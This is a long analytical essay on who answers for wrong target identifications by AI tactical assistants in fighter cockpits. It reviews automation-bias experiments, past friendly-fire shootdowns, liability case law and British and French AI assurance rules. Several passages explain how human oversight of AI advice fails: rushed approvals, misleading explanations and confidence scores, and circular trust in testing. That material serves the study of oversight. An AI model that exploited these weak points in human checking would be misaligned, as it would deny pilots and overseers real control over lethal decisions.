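This figure counts only cadets who abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, so it does not show that they caught over 90% of the wrong advice. There were only two possible answers, so when a cadet's first answer was wrong, the wrong advice agreed with it and gave the cadet no reason to switch. A friendly crew is in as much danger when the assistant confirms a pilot's mistake as when it changes the pilot's mind. In untimed practice the cadets got 77% of the pictures right. If they did equally well in the main test and kept any wrong answer that the AI confirmed, roughly 30% of the wrong advice would have got through.

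Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the testing was good, but it makes the arrangement somewhat circular. Reviewers can check an assistant lightly because they expect the pilot to catch its errors, while the pilot checks less because someone has supposedly tested it.

### Explanations and confidence scores

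Experiments outside air combat suggest that explanations meant to help pilots notice an assistant's bad reasoning could mislead them instead. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some participants started with the right answer and then saw a wrong suggestion from an AI. When the suggestion came with a text explanation, participants with no AI experience switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time. Bar charts misled participants with AI experience most often, and they switched 59.0% of the time.

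Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations helped people accept correct advice but not reject incorrect advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that Steyvers and colleagues tested 301 people and found that longer explanations made them more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were correct. Experts can also be misled. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), a study of search drones, five experts accepted a drone's mistaken decision and believed that a person was present when nobody was.

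Explanations sometimes make little difference to people's confidence in their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence on a seven-point scale was between 5.8 and 5.9 when the AI was right and between 5.6 and 5.8 when it was wrong, with or without explanations. People became more confident, however, when the AI expressed high certainty.

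Certainty scores therefore influence people, but a low score doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people relied less on advice with low confidence scores but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A low score might still prompt a pilot to call the command aircraft. With the failed transponder, though, the assistant may give wrong advice with a high score, which wouldn't prompt the call.

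In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI partner, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. A tactical assistant could similarly cite its evidence, as in "hostile: no transponder reply, came from the north". The pilot could then see how much the judgement depends on a missing reply, and couldn't tell this from an explanation that the contact "matches an enemy profile".

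Some of the explaining can happen on the ground. Before a simulated ship-navigation task, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025, *Transparent systems, opaque results*) told people which information an imperfect aid used. The explanation made them follow the aid more and perform better. A squadron briefing could do the same without taking any of the pilot's time in the air.

Another option is to let pilots form their own view before the label appears. In visual puzzles described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people with the least confidence in their first answer adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, while those with the most confidence did so 35.9% of the time. A pilot with a firm opinion would probably be harder to mislead but also harder to correct, and forming the opinion takes time.

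### Compared with what?

Pilots make mistakes on their own, and rejecting good advice can also kill people, for example if the contact is a bomber on its way to a city. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the identification. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, crews made the opposite mistake and accepted wrong identifications of friendly aircraft.

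People may often refuse good advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants who were wrong when the AI was right switched only about half the time. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, but I'd treat that figure with caution. Their total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number of easier pictures on which cadets should have received AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519), so the 44% probably includes many cases where the cadet already had the right answer.

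Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations to shoot, 20 of them at aircraft that aren't hostile. Pilots catch 10 of the 20 but also refuse 3% of the 980 good recommendations, or about 29. Together, the pilots and the assistant make about 39 mistakes. That is fewer than the 50 a pilot working alone would make with a 5% error rate, but more than the 20 that would result from always obeying the assistant. If all mistakes count equally, pilots who catch half the bad recommendations improve on the assistant only if they refuse fewer than about 1% of the good ones.

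That changes for a commander who considers a wrong shot nine times as bad as a missed one, because catching 10 wrong shots then offsets 90 missed ones. Pilots are then a useful check as long as they refuse fewer than about 9% of the good recommendations.

The NASA study shows a similar trade-off between a team and an unaided person. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.7. But Skitka's averages imply that on the 12 events where the aid failed, the unaided students got almost all right and the aided students got fewer than six right. The aided students got about 11 more of the ordinary events right and about 6 fewer of those 12. The aid was worth having only if a mistake on one of the 12 was less than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake.

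Testers could find out whether pilots can be the final check on a particular assistant by running the same contacts three times: with pilots alone, with the assistant's advice followed automatically, and with pilots who receive the advice and decide for themselves. They would need to use different pilots for each run or disguise the contacts so that nobody recognised them. They would count wrong shots and missed shots separately. Neither Hurault and colleagues nor Scielzo and Lin included pilots working without advice, so their results can't show whether the advice made the crews better or worse.

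### When the software acts first

So far, a pilot has had to act before the aircraft fires a missile. The April 2026 US targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI would act first and people would monitor it. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV, the doctrine says the speed of future warfare and enemies' own progress may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also tells the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and it holds commanders responsible for complying with the law of war whatever automated tools they use.

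The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, since it concerns present systems. But "in the loop" is vague enough to describe both a pilot who finds a contact and asks the assistant about it and one who approves every prompt within two seconds.

People can also be in the loop and check very little. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) uses as an illustration a disputed press account that operators of Israel's Lavender program checked only that each person the software selected was male. Such a check is independent of the software, but it can't distinguish a male civilian from a male fighter. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) warn more generally that speed, cognitive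 bias and system errors can distort human oversight.

When the pilot is too busy to consider a recommendation, software that needs approval does not act on it, but software that the pilot only monitors goes ahead. Suppose pilots have time to consider 60% of recommendations and catch half of the errors among those. They would consider 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations and miss 6, so requiring approval would still allow 6 wrong shots. Under monitoring, the 8 they did not consider would also go ahead, for a total of 14.

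Monitoring has an advantage over the approval rule, under which a pilot this busy would never get to 392 of the 980 good recommendations. Some of those contacts would be enemies about to shoot. Missing these recommendations could be the greater danger in a large missile attack, but probably not during a tense patrol near civil air routes.

Wolf argues that human oversight remains essential but that some precautions can, and sometimes must, come from sources other than the human operator. The new doctrine mentions one possible precaution, which is using AI to compare data from several platforms and corroborate a target. This could supply the independent information a pilot often lacks, provided the platforms have separate evidence. Two fighters that run the same model on the same datalink track would both label the friendly aircraft hostile, and each pilot might take the other's display as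 confirmation.

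## Who has answered for wrong identifications in the past?

American crews shot down an airliner in 1988, a British strike aircraft in 2003 and a US Navy fighter in 2024 after mistaking them for threats. Official inquiries followed each time, and some of the families went to court. None of the systems involved was AI in the modern sense. The Patriot missile system used in 2003 applied criteria people had programmed into it, and the Aegis combat system on the ships involved in 1988 and 2024 mostly gathered sensor data for sailors to interpret. But the crews, like a pilot with a tactical assistant, had to act quickly on a computer's picture of the sky, using equipment someone else had approved. With a learned model, the mistake would arise differently, but much the same people could answer for it.

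### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The ship shot the airliner down seven minutes later, killing all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data tapes.

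Aegis detected the aircraft almost at once and tracked it accurately. A sailor then challenged it electronically and got a reply in a military code that US intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner wasn't sending that code. The sailor's equipment received replies from a chosen area, which the sailor had set over the airfield and which didn't automatically follow the aircraft. Atmospheric conditions that day may have let the ship pick up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, though investigators couldn't confirm this.

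The sailor announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system, which made one person's inference from one stray reply look like a finding. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, called it a "positive, authoritative identification". Kahn and colleagues, in their study of cadets, wrote that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, which slightly overstates what it did. The system had the right data, which people misinterpreted, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

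A second error made the label more convincing. A petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although his console showed it climbing. The captain was watching a large screen that could not show altitude, and his air-warfare adviser relayed the report without checking the altitude on his own console. Medical experts suggested that the petty officer, under stress and already sure that an F-14 was attacking, had misperceived information that contradicted his belief.

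The crew had seven minutes and five seconds between detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire. Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before the decision and had less than a minute to decide. The missiles left 17 seconds after he turned the firing key and hit 21 seconds later. The airliner was inside its assigned corridor and still climbing.

Some of the weaknesses were visible beforehand. The large screen's design left out altitude. Ships also had standing guidance to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which Crist ordered his staff to correct. Crowe thought that without the F-14 report, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" under this default, and the crew would probably have done the same thing.

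The Navy had tested Aegis at sea through its own operational test force and accepted it for the fleet. The inquiry concentrated on what the captain knew, whether it was true, and what else influenced him, rather than on that approval. Specialists from the Aegis programme office helped analyse the tapes, so the office responsible for the system helped judge how it had performed. Crowe concluded that it had performed as designed, but he also recommended showing on the large screen whether a contact was climbing or descending, and finding a way to separate crucial information from the rest. These sensible changes suggest that "performed as designed" was too low a standard.

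Crowe held Iran principally responsible and found no culpable conduct aboard the ship. Crist was more critical of the air-warfare adviser and thought the adviser's last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the inquiry faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. Central Command had reported an administrative censure, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered it withdrawn, according to his memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

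The tapes did at least correct the public account. Crowe had first announced that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal corridor. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that all three statements were wrong. Without the Aegis recordings, the crew's mistaken version might have gone uncorrected.

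### The Patriot and the Tornado, 2003

On 22 March 2003 a US Army Patriot battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. The incident closely resembles the case of the friendly aircraft with a failed transponder. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

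The Patriot's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The system sent the contact an identification query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the contact as its flight path changed.

The computer displayed that symbol because its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Whoever set them had accepted more false alarms in return for fewer missed missiles, and the crew using the system may not have known this.

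The crew also had little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could send encrypted challenges, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. In training, they had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms.

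On the Tornado, ground crew had checked the transponder before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. There is no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any challenge during the mission. The board thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and found that certain power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. The crew therefore had no reason to follow the procedure for a failed transponder.

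The US Army had tested and fielded Patriot, and DOT&E had overseen tests of its newest version. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier training exercises. The panel also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot batteries, so there were millions of chances for a mistake. At a rate of one wrong shot per million encounters, two million encounters would produce two, and Patriots did shoot down two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C. The F/A-18C's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died on 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado crew, according to The Register (2004).

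The US and British governments explained the Tornado case differently. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot or its crew's rules and training. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister responsible, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

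That was probably true, but it left no one answerable for the broad criteria. The British summary lists them as a cause but does not name the person or office that approved them. A British board could not order anyone to change them either. It was able to have the Tornado's transponder investigated, and the commander who reviewed its findings recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. For the Patriot, the board recommended sending its report to the Americans and having British liaison officers follow up.

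### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, it fired missiles at two of the carrier's own F/A-18 Super Hornets as they came in to land. The crew of one jet ejected just before it was hit. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but didn't fire, according to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*.

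The ship's system had tagged the two jets as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi forces, who had just attacked. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. They expected the datalink and the identification system to show any that hadn't, but neither was reliable that night. The sailors on watch did not know that the identification system had failed, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A missing friendly reply is useful evidence only when the system is working, and nothing on the display showed the crew that it wasn't.

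According to press accounts of the heavily redacted report, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, although someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The accounts don't give the crew's decision time in seconds.

Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a fault that people knew about and tolerated. The datalink had been deteriorating for weeks, and the strike group had done little about the identification system's repeated failures on the same deployment. The Navy identified "significant degradation" in the ship's ability to share data early in the deployment, according to a report carried by Ubirata Online. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an outside commentary, makes the more serious allegation that one operator recognised a jet from its radar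 emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer because of a fault known since 2021. The Navy's public summary doesn't mention this, so it remains an allegation.

The Navy had approved the ship's Aegis software and certified the ship to deploy. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes a senior official telling reporters that fleet commanders certify only units that are manned, trained and equipped for the job. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, writing as fleet commander, admitted in the inquiry report, unusually for someone so senior, that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the state of the equipment and the crews' proficiency.

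Most of the blame still went to the captain. Investigators called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", though they also criticised others for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology. Seck reports that the Navy relieved Captain Justin Hodges in January 2025, but "relieved" can also describe a routine handover, and the Navy redacted any punishments.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the strike group as the causes. It does not mention software. On the day it came out, officers told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis faults, and that the identification problem had affected ships "across the board". It is fair to hold a captain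 responsible for failing to find out that his equipment was broken, but not for a software fault shared by much of the fleet.

Blame hasn't been proportional to harm in these cases. The Vincennes killed 290 people and its captain, Rogers, was cleared, while Hodges was faulted in the Gettysburg case, in which nobody died. There are decent reasons for the difference, since Rogers faced an unidentified aircraft from an Iranian military airfield and Hodges fired on jets landing on his own carrier. But it means a finding of fault against a commander is a poor guide to how badly a system misled its users.

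### Two losses still unexplained

In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es during an Iranian attack, and all six crew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed press reports, citing unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

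If fighters fired the shots, these losses would be more relevant to a cockpit assistant than anything that happened on a cruiser. No inquiry into either loss appears to be public yet, so outsiders can't tell what the pilots' displays showed.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who ask who was responsible for a shootdown may want quite different things.

Command responsibility, in the everyday military sense, means that commanders answer to their superiors for what their units do and may be reprimanded or lose their command. In international criminal law, the term more narrowly means that a superior can be guilty of subordinates' war crimes for failing to prevent or punish them. Legal liability means that a court can order someone to pay. State responsibility means that a country must make reparation to another for an internationally wrongful act, even if no individual was at fault.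 Technical accountability means that a particular person or office must find out why the system misled its users and fix it, or stop people from using it.

A government can compensate families without punishing anyone or redesigning equipment. After the Vincennes case, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the United States had told Iran it would compensate the families. Iran took its claim to the International Court of Justice, and the two countries settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, without admitting legal liability. The families were paid, but no commander was punished, and the payment didn't oblige anyone to redesign a display.

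In the Gettysburg case, the Navy is fixing the software, which is a kind of technical accountability, but the fix came after the loss. Somebody needed the authority and the duty to tell the crew to stop trusting the identification system during the weeks of known failures before it.

### Why the families of Flight 655 lost

US law makes it very hard to sue over a wrong identification in combat. The federal government can be sued only where it has consented. It gave broad consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but kept several exceptions, including one for claims "arising out of the combatant activities of the military" in wartime.

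Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the government and several companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court in California rejected both sets of claims. The court did not accept that the case was too political for judges, but it held that the fighting in the Gulf counted as wartime even though Congress had not declared war, so the wartime exception protected the government. The exception applied whether the ship had hit its intended target or the wrong one, and whether or not the crew had chosen wisely.

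The court's reasons are directly relevant to tactical advice. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is partly meant to make people more careful, and the court reasoned that Congress would not have wanted sailors to hesitate in battle for fear of a lawsuit. War also kills many innocent people without anyone's negligence, and the judges thought it would make little sense to compensate only those who could prove a mistake. Holding the companies liable would create a duty of care towards the target of an attack, which the exception existed to prevent.

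The last step is the hardest to accept. A sailor with one minute to decide may well need protection from second thoughts, but an engineer has months to lay out a display, so having some would do no harm.

### Soldiers, and the companies that equip them

American service members have even less chance of suing the government. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), which combined three claims, including one over a soldier's death in a barracks fire, the Supreme Court held that the government is not liable for injuries that arise from military service. It reasoned that the Act makes the government liable as a private person would be, and no private person commands an army. It also relied on the benefits Congress had already provided for injured soldiers and their families. Later decisions added that lawsuits would damage discipline. The bar also applies outside combat, so it would cover a pilot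 killed by a colleague's missile in training.

That leaves the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash sued the aircraft's manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The Supreme Court created a defence for contractors, which it restated in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). The defence protects a contractor from liability under state law if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government about the dangers it knew of. The idea is that a company shouldn't pay for a design choice that the government made. The Court also expected contractors to pass the cost of damages on to the government through higher prices.

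*Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft* (1993) went much further. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American aircraft fired a Maverick missile that killed US Marines in their armoured vehicle. Their families alleged that the missile had a manufacturing defect. *Boyle* doesn't cover such a claim, because a missile with a manufacturing defect by definition doesn't match its specifications. A federal trial court in California dismissed the case anyway. Following *Koohi*, it held that the federal interest in combat displaced state law even for manufacturing defects. It also thought a trial would expose state secrets and require judges to examine battlefield decisions to distinguish missile faults from pilot error.

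The Supreme Court has since made that reasoning harder to defend. Winston Hencely, an army specialist, suffered severe injuries in 2016 when a Taliban operative set off a bomb at Bagram, a US base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for the contractor Fluor, and the Army found that Fluor had supervised him negligently. Hencely sued Fluor, but a lower court threw out the case because it arose from combat. In April 2026 the Supreme Court voted six to three to reinstate it. The Court held that contractors in a war zone have no blanket protection from lawsuits, and that any protection depends on whether the suit really challenges a decision the military made. The three dissenters feared that juries would judge wartime policy, such as the Army's choice to let a former Taliban member work on the base.

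The ruling concerned a contract for services and didn't decide what happens when a weapon malfunctions. But a manufacturing defect isn't the military's decision, so a court might well decide *Bentzlin* differently today. The *Koohi* companies would have a better case if they could show that the Navy had approved the features in question. Bloomberg Law expected contractors to reconsider their risks and prices (*Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*, 2026).

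A tactical assistant would raise a new question about the *Boyle* defence, because courts would have to decide whether approving a program's test results amounts to approving its specifications. Under *Boyle*, if the government specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity, for example, the maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature, because the contract did not forbid one. A contract for an assistant might likewise require 95% accuracy and leave the rest to the developer. No official would have approved the weight that a neural network gives to a missing transponder reply, because nobody wrote that weight down. The developer could answer that the government had tested this exact version and accepted its behaviour.

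The duty to warn is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only dangers that the supplier knows about. The *Boyle* Court included it so that suppliers wouldn't gain by withholding what they know, but a company that never tests its assistant on friendly aircraft with dead transponders has no known failures in those cases to disclose.

### The British tank case

Three days after the Patriot destroyed the Tornado, a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another outside Basra, killing two soldiers and wounding two. The official inquiry took years, partly because it had to wait for a police investigation that ended in May 2004, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*.

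The family of one of the dead and two of the injured sued the Ministry of Defence. They argued that the ministry should have fitted the tanks with available equipment for identifying friendly vehicles and trained crews better in recognising them. They did not challenge the gunner's decision to fire. British soldiers can bring such claims because Parliament lifted an earlier bar in 1987. The ministry relied on combat immunity, a judge-made doctrine that nobody owes a duty of care during active operations against an enemy.

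In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court let the claims go ahead by four votes to three. The majority read combat immunity narrowly, holding that it protects decisions made in the heat of battle but doesn't automatically extend to buying equipment and planning training, which happen well before the fighting, when there is time to think. They held that a trial court needed to hear the evidence before deciding whether the ministry had been negligent, and warned it not to impose unrealistic or excessive duties.

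The dissenting judges thought courts could not keep procurement decisions separate from battlefield decisions. Money spent on identification equipment can't be spent on armour, so a court can't easily judge one purchase without judging the whole budget. A commander might also have sent the tanks forward knowing that they lacked the equipment, which would make the two kinds of decision hard to separate. These objections are serious, but they may be better reasons for being slow to find negligence than for refusing to look at the evidence.

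The majority's approach, applied to a cockpit assistant, would protect the pilot who fires and perhaps the commander who sets the firing threshold that night. It might not protect a ministry that bought the assistant two years earlier without asking how it treated silent transponders. But since 2021, British law has barred most injury claims over operations abroad after six years, and the tank inquiry shows that an official investigation can use up much of that time.

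### Does immunity leave bad advice uncorrected?

The case for immunity in battle is strong. A captain who waits for certainty or worries about a court case may lose the ship. Judges relying on classified records years later would struggle to determine what was reasonable for a captain with a minute to decide.

The objection is that the same protection covers people who were never in danger. Suppose a developer knows of a fault that would cost $3 million to fix and has a 2% chance each year of causing a death for which a court might award $20 million. The expected liability is $400,000 a year, or $4 million over ten years, so the developer should fix the fault if it can be sued. With full immunity, it saves $3 million by doing nothing, unless the customer notices. Government testers face even less of this pressure, since US law generally turns a negligence claim against a federal employee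 into one against the government, which can then rely on its own exceptions to liability.

A military can get faults corrected without anyone being held liable. After the Vincennes case, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked for better displays without a court order, and the Navy found $55 million for Aegis after the Gettysburg shootdown. A military has reason to act when it loses its own aircraft. It can also write penalties into contracts or refuse delivery, and it has access to classified error rates that a victim's family would probably never see. A developer facing lawsuits might just add the $4 million to its price. That would improve the software only if a competitor offered something safer.

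But those corrections came after a shootdown. The Patriot's identification problems had appeared in exercises, and the Gettysburg's had gone on for weeks, but no one was made to act in time. The prospect of a lawsuit might have helped, since it gives developers and testers a financial reason to fix a known fault before anyone dies. No court has yet made a developer or tester pay for a wrong identification in combat, so it's hard to be confident that the threat would work.

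The distinction in *Smith* looks like the best compromise available. The fear that liability will cause hesitation justifies protecting the person who has to fire, but it is a weak reason to protect someone choosing classification criteria in an office. It still carries some weight there when an update is urgent, and a court could allow for that by asking what the tester knew and how much time there was. The court would need a record of which errors the testers had found, who had seen the results, and who had decided to field the system anyway.

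## Has any state or programme named an owner for advice quality?

No published rule in Britain, France, Germany, Sweden or the United States seems to create a post whose holder has a written duty to judge a tactical assistant's advice and the power to keep the assistant out of the cockpit. That official's signature would be the simplest record of responsibility. British policy contains most of the elements of such a post, and France has an official whose title comes close to describing it.

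### Britain's rules for dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is a directive for everyone in the ministry who develops or uses AI. It covers tactical advice much more clearly than airworthiness rules do. Its examples of software in scope include "mission tactics engines" and programs that identify objects in surveillance data. The required level of confidence depends on "mission risk" as well as safety risk, so bad advice matters even if the aircraft flies as it should.

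Project teams must set performance targets for the conditions of use and show that the AI meets them. They must keep separate data for training, developers' tests, and verification by a different team. After retraining, they must check that the software can still do what it did before. A team that did all this for friendly aircraft with failed transponders would produce much of the evidence that airworthiness engineers and weapon safety boards don't ask for.

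Under the technical guidance, developers may have to over-represent rare classes in the data so that the software learns to recognise them. This can distort the probabilities it reports. Suppose an assistant is trained on equal numbers of hostile and non-hostile contacts, and a pilot then takes it on a patrol where 5% of contacts are hostile. When it reports a 90% chance that a contact is hostile, that means odds of 9 to 1, based on the even mix in its training data. On patrol the starting odds are 1 to 19, so the true odds are 9 to 19, or a 32% chance. Engineers can easily correct for this if they know the real mix of contacts. The directive requires teams to describe their data distributions, so a careful team would probably notice the problem.

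Each main branch of the UK Ministry of Defence, including the Royal Air Force, has to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). RAISOs make sure that their branch has suitable processes, and they submit an annual statement backed by evidence. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry's report on the scheme's first year, explains that they are not responsible for "system-level assurance" and do not act as testers or certifiers. The RAF's RAISO could therefore truthfully report that every project had followed the rules without knowing how often any AI assistant misidentifies friendly forces as hostile.

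Approval of a particular use depends on its ethical risk rating:

| Ethical risk that remains after controls | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The branch itself, such as the RAF |
| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the investment committee |
| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |

These approvers can refuse, and the directive accepts that AI is too hard to assure in some applications and that the ministry must not adopt it there. The weak point is the risk rating, which teams base on the risk that would remain if the controls were "working as intended". For a tactical assistant, the main control is the pilot, but the public text does not require teams to measure how often pilots reject wrong labels before rating the risk. A team that assumes pilots will reject nearly every wrong label could rate the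 remaining risk as moderate, and the RAF would then approve its own assistant. If the team assumed that pilots reject half, the same software might go to a ministry-wide committee.

AI "in kinetic effects" gets special attention, as do novel and contentious uses. An assistant that recommends missile shots arguably belongs in that group, although it doesn't fire anything. But here too, projects have to refer such uses to the ministry's AI policy unit only if the ethical risk rating is high enough.

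JSP 936 comes closest to naming an owner in its rule that "risk owners" must judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the system's life. However, the directive doesn't assign the risk of a wrong "hostile" label to a specific post, because the ministry thought its organisations too varied for fixed roles. If the job went to the official in charge of the project, that person would also be answering for cost and schedule. The Pentagon avoids this conflict of interest in airworthiness by keeping the assessing office independent.

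Two of the most useful provisions for a pilot are only recommendations. The first is that where AI gives "advice" to an operator, teams should identify the operator's other sources of information. This would help guard against a failed transponder, since it would reveal that the pilot had no other source. The second is that a relevant expert should check AI output that supports a risky decision. This suits a planning staff, but a pilot with ten seconds to decide can't wait for an expert.

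If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must also withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. This duty is stronger than anything in the Pentagon's AI test manual, which doesn't name anyone who must switch a system off. But the duty works only if someone has already decided how many wrong labels are acceptable.

The ministry acknowledges that it has far to go in applying the directive, which the cover note describes as in many ways an "ideal end state". By late 2025, every RAISO reported that finding enough qualified people was the biggest challenge. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight kinds of difficulty in applying the directive, including managing evidence and human-AI interaction. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioners'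 handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects. The ethical risk assessment toolkit was not public when a project with the ministry's research laboratory compiled its *Supporting Resources*. Outsiders therefore can't easily work out what rating a tactical assistant would get.

### Two British rulebooks for one aircraft

JSP 936 applies alongside the rules of the Military Aviation Authority, the airworthiness regulator. The Authority's 2025 notice on AI takes its definition of AI and its principle of reliability from JSP 936. The notice begins by citing the spread of AI in "decision support tools", but its guidance is aimed at AI that affects flight safety.

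For a certified aircraft, the applicant should raise a formal review item and agree with the regulator how to assure the AI. The regulator also recommends that early machine-learning systems stay fixed once trained, which would be awkward for an assistant that engineers retrain between flights. Both points are guidance, since the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA regulatory notices* (2025) states that such notices are not regulatory requirements.

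A project that put an assistant in a British fighter would probably submit the assistant's recommended turns to both the airworthiness reviewers and the JSP 936 reviewers, but its "hostile" labels only to the JSP 936 reviewers. The public text of JSP 936 doesn't mention the Military Aviation Authority, so it provides no procedure for passing a problem between the two groups. An airworthiness engineer who noticed that the assistant ignored civil air routes would have to find out whom to tell.

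### France combines jobs that others divide

The French procurement agency, the DGA, buys military aircraft, checks that they meet their specifications, and acts as the technical authority for their design. A decree from the French government (2013) divides airworthiness duties among this technical authority, the forces that operate the aircraft, and a state aviation safety authority, the DSAÉ. DSAÉ (2018) explained that the safety authority is responsible for issuing a certificate to each new aircraft, while the technical authority is responsible for the airworthiness of the design. According to DSAÉ (2024), the arrangement is meant to separate regulation from operation. The DGA still both buys the aircraft and is responsible for the airworthiness of their design.

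This arrangement has an advantage for tactical advice because the engineers who certify the aircraft work for the same agency as those who check whether its radar and software meet the contract's requirements. The DGA could reject a version that applied too many wrong "hostile" labels, but only if someone had written a limit into the contract. An agency that wants its aircraft delivered is also under pressure to be lenient.

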